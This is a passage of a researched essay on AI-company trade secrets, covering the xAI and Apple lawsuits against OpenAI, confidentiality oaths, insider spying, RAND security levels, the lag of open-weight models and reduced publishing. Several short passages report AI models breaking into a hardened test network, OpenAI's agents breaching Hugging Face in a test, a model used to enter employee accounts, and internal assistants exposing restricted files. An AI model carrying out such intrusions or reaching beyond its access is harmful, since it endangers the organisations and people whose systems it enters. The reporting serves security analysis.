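xAI's second attempt came down to one event, a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had disclosed its techniques for the later stages of training Grok 4. Beck Reed Riden explain that the judge found two separate faults in this.

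One was about what OpenAI knew. xAI's theory was that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", that OpenAI's engineers took this to mean confidential to xAI, and that they realised the material was a trade secret. Each step had an innocent explanation. For instance, "confidential" could have referred to Li's promise to OpenAI to keep the recruitment process private. When an innocent explanation is equally plausible, the plaintiff has to allege facts that tend to rule it out, and xAI had none.

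The claim's other fault would have defeated it even if Li had disclosed everything. Under American law, acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret counts as misappropriation. An interviewer who merely listens has not disclosed or used anything, and Lin held that acquiring a secret requires some active step. So a candidate who reveals a former employer's methods may be liable, while the company that hears them is not, unless it did something to get them or later uses them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) notes that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

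The rule is sensible for job interviews, since otherwise any company could be sued because a candidate said too much. But it leaves AI companies exposed when a valuable method is short enough to explain in an interview. To win, the former employer would have to prove that the rival later used the method, and it would have to persuade the judge to let the case proceed before it could demand the rival's internal records.

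Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June 2026, calling further attempts "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. The ruling concerns only what xAI alleged, because no court heard evidence about what Li said in the presentation. In July xAI gave notice of appeal and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on as Apple secrets fight*. The judge refused the costs on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath's (2026) *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*. The dismissal doesn't affect xAI's separate case against Li.

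### Apple's better-documented claim

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, three and a half weeks after xAI's defeat, and alleged the kind of active conduct that xAI could not. Apple says Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept an Apple laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also says Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. Anadolu's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI and that Apple doesn't claim hiring them was unlawful.

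At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reports that the judge can enforce the agreement. Apple thus got most of the protection it wanted in about three months, before proving its claims.

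OpenAI denies the allegations and countersued in late November, accusing Apple of stealing OpenAI's secrets and of using unfair employment agreements to stop people from leaving. OpenAI says a former employee sent himself more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files and then went back to Apple. Apple has since asked to expand its case to cover at least 481 trade secrets (Mekelburg, *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*).

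### Would an oath work better?

Employees of AI companies usually promise confidentiality by signing a contract like xAI's. There is no well-known example of an AI company that makes its employees swear an oath. An oath of confidentiality is a solemn promise, sworn or signed, that rests on personal honour or public law as well as contract. Some trades and governments have relied on such oaths for centuries.

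Craft guilds in medieval Europe commonly had their members swear to obey the guild's rules, which could include keeping its methods from outsiders. English apprentices promised in a written indenture to keep their master's secrets, which was closer to a modern employment contract. The glassmakers of Venice had written statutes by 1271, which guild members swore to observe. In 1291 the Republic moved their furnaces to the island of Murano, citing the risk of fire, but the move also made the glassmakers easier to watch. Venice forbade them to take their craft abroad and threatened to punish the relatives of those who did.

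Some glassmakers left anyway. A Venetian, Jacopo Verzelini, obtained a royal monopoly on making Venetian-style glass in England in the 1570s, and in the 1660s the French government lured mirror-makers from Murano to Paris. Venice still led the luxury glass trade for a long time, perhaps because the oaths and threats delayed its competitors, or perhaps because the work was hard to copy. The history doesn't show which explanation is right, let alone what the oath achieved apart from the threats.

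The modern American equivalent is Standard Form 312, which people sign before the US government lets them see classified information. It is a contract, but signing it has some of the solemnity of an oath, with a security briefing and a witness. The duty lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. Signers agree that the government may take any money they earn from an unauthorised disclosure, and the form cites the criminal laws that apply. Employees of AI companies who do classified government work sign it too, but it doesn't cover a company's own training methods unless the government has classified them.

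In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against a former CIA officer who had broken such a promise. Frank Snepp had agreed to publish nothing about the agency without its approval, but he published a book about the American withdrawal from Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. The Court still made Snepp hand over everything he earned from the book, including about $60,000 he had received in advances.

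The Court's reasoning applies in part to companies. It said that Snepp held a position of trust and had broken that trust by bypassing the review, whatever the book contained. Ordinary damages would have been useless because nobody could measure the harm, and punitive damages might have required a trial in which the government had to reveal the secrets it was protecting. Taking the book's profits avoided both problems. xAI's agreement uses similar language, since employees acknowledge that the job creates "a relationship of confidence and trust". But Snepp had worked for an intelligence agency, and even then three justices dissented. A private company would probably find it harder to take a former employee's earnings from a book that revealed no secrets.

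An oath could add something to a contract that people sign unread along with their tax forms, because swearing in front of colleagues makes the promise memorable and makes breaking it a matter of personal honour. There is some experimental evidence that oaths change behaviour. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała, Elbæk and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on about 21,500 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could gain money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no clear effect. The game was played online for small sums, and none of the participants was working for a foreign government, so the result supports only a modest hope that a well-worded oath would make ordinary staff more careful.

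Public law can also attach criminal penalties to an oath, as it does for perjury. In Li's case, xAI could sue him if he lied in the termination certificate, but the judge also ordered him to answer xAI's written questions under oath, and lying in those answers would be a crime. A company can't create that penalty just by having employees swear an oath. Unless a law gives it force, a private oath gives the employer no remedy that the contract doesn't already provide, and it is usually vaguer than the contract about what the secrets are, how long the duty lasts and what the employee must return. It may also make a conscientious person feel bound to keep quiet about wrongdoing that the law would let them report.

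### People who don't fear a lawsuit

US prosecutors accused two former employees of Twitter, now called X, of passing users' private information to Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo stayed in the United States, where a jury convicted him in 2022 and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and has never stood trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia or China.

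Harsher contracts don't help much with somebody like Alzabarah, as some invented figures show. Suppose a thief would gain $2 million, but would lose $10 million in shares, damages and future salary if the company caught him within reach of a court. If he plans to stay in California and the company has a 50% chance of finding out, his expected loss is $5 million, more than he would gain. If he plans to leave, and would already be abroad in 19 out of 20 of the cases where the company finds out, the same 50% chance gives him an expected loss of only $250,000. Making the penalties five times as heavy would raise that to $1.25 million, which is still less than he would gain.

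Few people make this calculation. A $10 million penalty may matter even less to spies who act out of loyalty or because somebody has threatened their family.

A recipient abroad is also hard to pursue in US courts. Sarah Tishler, the trade-secret lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, told the New York Times that it would be "very challenging" for a US court to deal with conduct outside the country. She was talking about Chinese companies that distil American models, but the same difficulty applies to a foreign company that receives stolen documents.

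Employees who intend to keep their promise of confidentiality may still give secrets away without noticing. OpenAI's security training includes the example of a spy who brings a child to the same playground as an employee, makes friends and asks about work. Other warnings concern people who listen in cafés or offer romance, according to Mint.

The contract is more useful against a spy who is still in the country. It entitles the company to demand devices and passwords, dismiss the person and go to court within days. These measures depend on the company discovering the spying in time. xAI discovered the copying 17 days after it allegedly took place. By then Li could have left the country, though he was still in California.

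## Do secrecy measures stop spies?

Besides using contracts, AI companies restrict which files employees can open, where they can talk about their work and which devices they can use, to prevent leaks or at least discover them sooner. These measures can protect model weights fairly well. They are much less effective at protecting an idea that fits into a few sentences, and they can't stop a rival from having the same idea independently.

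### Tents, fingerprints and whiteboards

The central measure is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the information their work requires. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". According to a 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, OpenAI had reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms and products, and limited where they could discuss it. An engineer would have to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before mentioning a project at lunch.

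OpenAI had also installed fingerprint scanners at its offices and blocked its computers from connecting to the wider internet unless somebody approves each connection. An ordinary office network allows every connection except those that look dangerous. Blocking by default helps because malicious software that finds a valuable file still has to send it somewhere.

OpenAI said Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins points out that at about the same time Meta was offering some OpenAI staff enormous bonuses to change jobs, so OpenAI may have been at least as worried about an American competitor.

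Staff training covers smaller habits. Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited someone on the kitchen or cleaning staff. Trainers also describe an American diplomat in Russia whom a foreign service tried to seduce with a blonde woman carrying champagne, then a redheaded woman, then a young man. There is no public evidence on whether this training has stopped a spy, but it costs very little.

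Companies also monitor how employees use their access. Software can learn which files an engineer normally opens and raise an alarm when he suddenly downloads thousands from another team's project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe "canary traps", in which a company plants false information to detect leaks. If each recipient gets a slightly different version, the leaked version shows who leaked it.

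Monitoring is better at catching people who copy files than people who remember things. Even copying can go unnoticed, as Ding's did for almost a year at Google. An employee who reads only documents he is authorised to read, and then describes them to somebody over dinner, leaves no unusual activity for the software to detect.

Companies' own AI tools can also undo compartmentalisation. If a company restricts a folder but lets its internal assistant read every folder, an employee who can't open a document in it can ask the assistant what the document says. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies see this as a growing concern. Alfozan's alleged searches at OpenAI went through an internal AI tool, though it isn't clear that the tool showed him anything he was barred from seeing.

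### RAND's five levels

People in the industry usually describe a company's security with a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
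| 3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

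A level 4 system should "likely" stop most level 4 attacks, while the strongest claim anyone could plausibly make for a level 5 system is that it stops most level 5 attacks. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the top states can each run more than a hundred level 4 operations a year. A company at level 3 should expect to lose anything that one of those states wants enough to use one of these operations on.

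Level 3 covers insiders, but mainly those with access and few other resources, such as a disgruntled researcher. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service is much harder to stop, because they have both access and the service's help.

Some of the early steps for protecting weights are simple. At level 2, a company must keep them only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026 and found no equally simple rule for those. At their level 2, a company must share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, each project becomes a formal compartment with its own codeword, access list and NDA, and staff may not use their own devices for research.

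At level 4, researchers would work on networks with no outside connection, in soundproofed rooms without Wi-Fi. They would have to report relationships, submit publications for review, and take holidays, because a colleague who fills in may notice something odd. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets from home, and some staff might live on site.

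These lists come from the judgement of 20 experts RAND consulted in 2025, not from data on which companies lost secrets. Most of the experts worked in security, and only one was listed as an AI researcher. They rated misconfigured systems, exposed passwords and former employees as openings that even an amateur could exploit, which suggests a company should address these before it buys soundproofing.

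### Where the companies stand

Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on reaching level 5, estimated in the talk *Security* that in May 2025 most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving solidly into level 3, while a few might have started on level 4 and some were much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3, which isn't enough against states. It also describes a breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company gave it to a limited set of organisations.

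Both are outsiders' estimates. Companies don't publish detailed audits, partly for the good reason that a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Their published plans aren't much more informative. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, Google DeepMind recommends security levels from 2 to 4 depending on what a model can do, and level 4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement. The site found no details that would make the plan credible.

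The scale may also be getting out of date, because it measures attackers by their staff, time and money. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a test on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. Two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The newer one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's amateur attacker could easily afford that, but couldn't have done the work themselves.

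The test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But a company that reached level 3 against human attackers in 2025 may need to do more to stay there.

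### The warnings inside OpenAI

In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI staff had begun raising security concerns before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff took the concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

Their main complaint was about how much any one employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, or monorepo, so anybody with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, online services for sharing code and messages. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes, or isolated environments,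 where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked.

The warnings included a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher. He showed it to some board members after that year's break-in to the company's messaging system.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo holds only part of its code and no model weights. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and had restricted access to sensitive research documents.

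The sources were anonymous, and they may describe OpenAI harshly because they warned it for years without success. But OpenAI's reply mostly narrows their account without contradicting it, and some outside evidence supports them. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the monorepo.

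That was about a year after the reports of information tenting. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI put its most valuable projects in tents and left most of its other code open to every engineer. An attacker could still learn a good deal from the open code, since the code around a secret project may show what the project needs.

The monorepo's size and complexity used to offer some protection because a thief might not have known where to look, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI's president, Brockman, makes a similar point about cyberattacks in *The Defender's Window*, writing that AI makes old bugs and forgotten permissions easier to find. Any company that has relied on clutter to hide things has the same problem.

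In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to a single source cited by Reuters. The move suggests that OpenAI considered its security inadequate. It's too early to know how much the work has achieved.

### Which secrets can a company keep?

Secrecy measures work best for model weights, because their size makes them slow to steal. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and the company limits the servers that hold them to sending out one megabyte a second. Copying the weights would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Copying a 300-word description of a training method at that speed would take a fraction of a second.

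Access limits protect weights better when there are few copies. Thiergart said in 2025 that some researchers still had weights on their own machines. As far as the public knows, nobody stole weights in the Google and OpenAI cases. This is consistent with access limits working, but the public also wouldn't know about a theft by a competent thief.

Compartmentalisation can help protect algorithmic secrets by reducing the number of people who could leak them. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If 400 people know it, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 98%. With 40 people it is 33%, and with ten it is just under 10%. The company can't cut the group to zero, since somebody has to use the method. The real chance per person is unknown, and is probably much higher for people about to change jobs.

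Even if a company perfectly restricted access to a method, other people could still discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can also infer parts of a model's design from its test results, its answers and how quickly it responds. Competitors learn some things from the company's own marketing. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, needs no insider, so fingerprint scanners do not prevent it.

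Executives have to discuss product plans and negotiations in meetings, so inspecting the rooms and restricting who can enter them would probably protect these secrets better than any measure on the company's network.

### What the lag of open-weight models tells us

The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese companies. The time these models take to match the leading American ones is therefore an indirect clue to how well American companies keep their secrets.

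Open-weight models were 93 days behind closed models on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka counted the days since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

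Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the same group, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tests in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found that open ones trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look better than they are.

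A lag of three or four months is short, but it isn't proof of spying. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch, which wasn't unusual. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and Meta is an American company with the money and engineers to build such a model by itself.

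Rivals can catch up quickly by innocent means. Researchers publish a lot, engineers change jobs, and a rival who knows that something is possible can skip the approaches that would have failed. Distillation probably also explains part of the lag, but that is a different problem from a leak.

A short lag doesn't show that secrecy is useless either, because nobody knows how long the lag would be without it. If anyone could download the leading companies' weights and training methods, open-weight models might catch up within days, so secrecy may account for most of the three-month lag. The index also leaves out cost. A company without a secret method may have to spend twice as much on computing to reach the same score, so the secret could still be very valuable. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer than the public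 one.

At most, the lag reflects what developers choose to publish. A government that had stolen a model's weights could run the model in secret, with no effect on any index, and would have little reason to reveal it. Some people in the industry have missed this. Researchers from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, heard of a security official at a leading company who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's had appeared in China (The Washington Times, 2024).

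The lag suggests how long a secret needs to last. If competitors will match a model within about four months whatever the company does, protecting an ordinary training method for two years is mostly wasted effort. A measure that delays a thief by six months may be as good as one that stops him forever. A company would want lasting protection for weights that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because they remain dangerous after better models exist.

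If the cybersecurity lag holds at six or seven months, then in the first half of 2027 attackers should be able to download a model about as good as the ones in the British test. They could then remove its safeguards.

### What security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect employees to start noticing the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a company operates. The experts they consulted mostly agreed. Neither those who wanted strong security nor those who complained about the expense disputed the threat or the expense, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it.

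Much of the harm from secrecy measures comes from researchers sharing less with each other. A researcher in one compartment may spend three weeks on an experiment that has already failed in another, because nobody was allowed to tell her. Machine learning grew out of universities, where people talk openly about their work. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve some of that openness to attract staff and because it leads to new ideas. Researchers who could work elsewhere may not want an employer that reviews their publications and asks about their relationships.

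Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach level 5, thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of American government programmes would reduce their productivity too much. She also thinks government security clearances take too long, that companies can't replace their many foreign researchers, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Because she works on level 5, her doubts are fairly strong evidence that companies can't simply copy the methods of intelligence agencies.

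Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense, and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure even against America's greatest adversaries. He was describing the companies' incentives and may not have approved of them.

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI argued the opposite in 2024. He called it an "illusion" that companies must skip security to stay ahead of China, because China was routinely stealing what they developed. If he was right, a company that moves faster also speeds up China's progress. But he offered no public evidence that theft was routine, and the cases that have reached court since then don't show that it was.

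DePue and Harris are partly talking about different rivals. Suppose, using invented figures, that strict security slows a company's progress by a tenth, from 12 months' worth in a year to 10.8, but keeps a thief six months behind instead of two. The company's lead over the thief has tripled, but a competitor that steals nothing and skips the security is now 1.2 months ahead and may take its customers. A company that worries mainly about that competitor will skip the security too, even if every company would prefer that they all adopted it.

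Companies do sometimes accept a delay. In August 2026 OpenAI temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, with a two-week pause in one kind of training, to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This followed a test in which its own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and early signs that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. Two weeks is a small loss compared with a tenth of a year's progress, and OpenAI was worried about what its models might do as well as about who might steal them.

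A rule that applied to every American company would remove the advantage of skipping security, which is one reason some people want the government to set the standard or run the security itself. Foreign companies would not have to follow the rule, and it would slow them down only if they had been relying on stolen work.

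## What does science lose when companies stop publishing?

Security rules slow research inside an AI company because colleagues share less with each other. Scientists outside lose more, since they see only what the company decides to publish. In the 2010s the leading companies published much of their best work, and universities and rivals built on it. The companies now hold back most of what would explain how their strongest models work. As a result, outsiders can't check important claims, and rivals spend money rediscovering what another company already knows.

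### How the companies closed

AI used to be unusually open for a commercial technology. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the code. Allowing this served the companies' own interests, because papers build a researcher's reputation with future employers and a company that banned them would have struggled to hire the best people. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies spent a decade luring academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing.

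Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. At its founding in 2015, OpenAI had said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts.

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights) and listed the sources of its training text with their proportions. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or design, the computing power used, the data or the training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Other observers noted that the secrecy began just as the models became commercially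 useful. Both explanations could be true, so it is hard to tell how much safety influenced the decision.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for publishing studies, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers the company considers strategic have to wait six months before publication. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," one researcher said, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

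A six-month delay does science little harm, but papers that never appear do more. Researchers said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. An unflattering comparison reveals no training method, so withholding it mainly makes the company look better in the published record. According to a personal blog post, Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that telling researchers early what they can publish avoids wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

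In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold papers had changed jobs within Google over the previous year (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is DeepMind's best-known contribution to open science, and more than two million researchers have used it. Moving the people who wrote those papers could reduce the number of similar papers as effectively as a rule restricting publication.

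By autumn 2026 even the general design of a leading model was closely guarded. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the kind of access its own employees have, but excluded model designs from what employees should share with them.

### What the paper counts show

Counts of published papers give a less dramatic picture. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding fell after 2020, and *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share written jointly by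 companies and universities has fallen since about 2021. These declines began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed can't have started them.

Companies may be posting some of the missing papers as preprints, which is faster and cheaper than getting them into a conference. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that the number of industry-only AI preprints kept growing from 2021 to 2025.

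Few AI start-ups publish much research. A Stanford team led by John Ioannidis looked at 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion each and found that 166 had never led a paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. In 2025 the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1%. OpenAI had the most citations, but only eight of its researchers had written five or more papers, in a company of about 4,500 people. The sample leaves out Google and Meta, which aren't start-ups, and many of the 317 probably build products on other companies' models and have little research to publish. The team also found almost no correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers (0.017), so investors don't seem to mind when companies don't publish.

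Meanwhile, published papers have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% of papers shared only data in 2024. In an earlier study, researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. If those rates hold generally, about 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% = 64% of papers from 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. Those rates come from only 22 papers, so the estimate is rough.

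Since 2018, industry papers have described their methods more fully than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the work companies still publish may be essentially academic research, whose code no longer gives them an edge. If that's right, the published literature is getting more reliable while covering less of the work on the most capable models. Counting papers can't show this, because a paper as important as the one that introduced the transformer counts the same as a minor one.

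### What outsiders can't do

An independent team reproduces a result by following the original documentation and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose data and training method are secret. They can still test the finished model through the company's public service, but if it scores well, they may not be able to tell whether it reasons better or the questions were in its training data. They also can't work out which change in training caused the improvement, which is what other scientists most want to know. If the company withdraws the model, nobody else can repeat even the tests.

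Secrecy also makes rivals duplicate work. In the earlier example, Alder's training recipe would cost $12 million in experiments to rediscover. If five rivals each do that, they spend $60 million learning what Alder already knew. Some of this repetition would be useful to science if the rivals published it, because it would independently confirm the result. But they keep their results secret too, so nobody else learns that the recipe works.

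Academics also tend to study old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses an index of ability to compare the best model listed in each of about 12,500 papers with the best one available at the time. The gap grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026. In medicine, the average study in mid-2026 appeared about a year and a half after the release of the newest model family it named, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Randomised trials lagged much further than preprints.

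Secrecy probably explains little of this lag. Anyone can pay to use the newer public models, and slow trials, slow journals and small budgets would delay academics even if companies published everything.

Researchers who need to look inside a model need its weights, so they work on open-weight models, which are only a few months behind closed models on general ability. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used versions of Meta's Llama models to develop safety tools or study attacks. Several of the resulting techniques later worked on closed models. The paper proposes requiring companies to release small models as stand-ins for their secret ones. As evidence that this would cost them little, it cites Meta's report that giving away Llama did not measurably reduce its sales of access to models. But Meta earns most of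 its money from advertising, and OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose. A small model similar enough to be useful might also reveal the design of the large one.

Open-weight models don't help scientists study a design that only one company uses. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. A published description of the design would let outside scientists judge who was right.

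Companies may also hold back findings that contain no technical secrets. In 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI might do, as Landymore recounts in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Four sources said at least two members of its economics team had left in frustration. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was drifting from real research towards propaganda for its employer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then wrote to staff that OpenAI shouldn't avoid hard subjects but was also responsible for finding solutions because it puts AI into the world, an argument unrelated to espionage.

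### Inventions the US government hid

When an AI company hides a result, the loss of later work is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers outsiders would have written. The US government ran something close to an experiment on this question during the Second World War.

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. The applicant could offer the invention to the government but received no patent while the order lasted. From 1941, an applicant who revealed the invention could go to prison for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one application in 25. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share was around one in four at the height of the war. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled almost all the remaining orders, leaving fewer than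 800 in force, most on nuclear inventions.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass cancellation to measure how secrecy affected later invention. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, and these would have attracted more follow-on work anyway, which would have distorted a direct comparison with ordinary patents. Gross therefore compared secret inventions that had been hidden for different lengths of time. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one filed in spring 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and ordinary patents in the same technical class, then checked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. He tracked follow-on work mainly by whether later patents cited the invention. Patent examiners added most of these citations, so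 they show that somebody went on to invent something closely related, whether or not that inventor had read the earlier patent.

Among companies that had no government contract for war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the age and class of the patent. The difference came mostly from inventions that followed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, though inventors did not forget the hidden ideas for good.

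The orders also harmed the companies that received them. Companies with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It came mostly from small companies and those without war contracts. At Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the product catalogues of 1944 and 1946.

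Gross found no loss of citations for inventions by the government's war research contractors. These contractors could ask permission to share secret work with trusted suppliers, so limited sharing may have preserved much of the value. Having the government as a customer probably helped too.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patent applications. The words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. But this is weak evidence about what enemies knew, because spies don't publish the designs they steal. Soviet spies got bomb designs out of the Manhattan Project, whose patents Gross excluded because they mostly stayed secret after the war.

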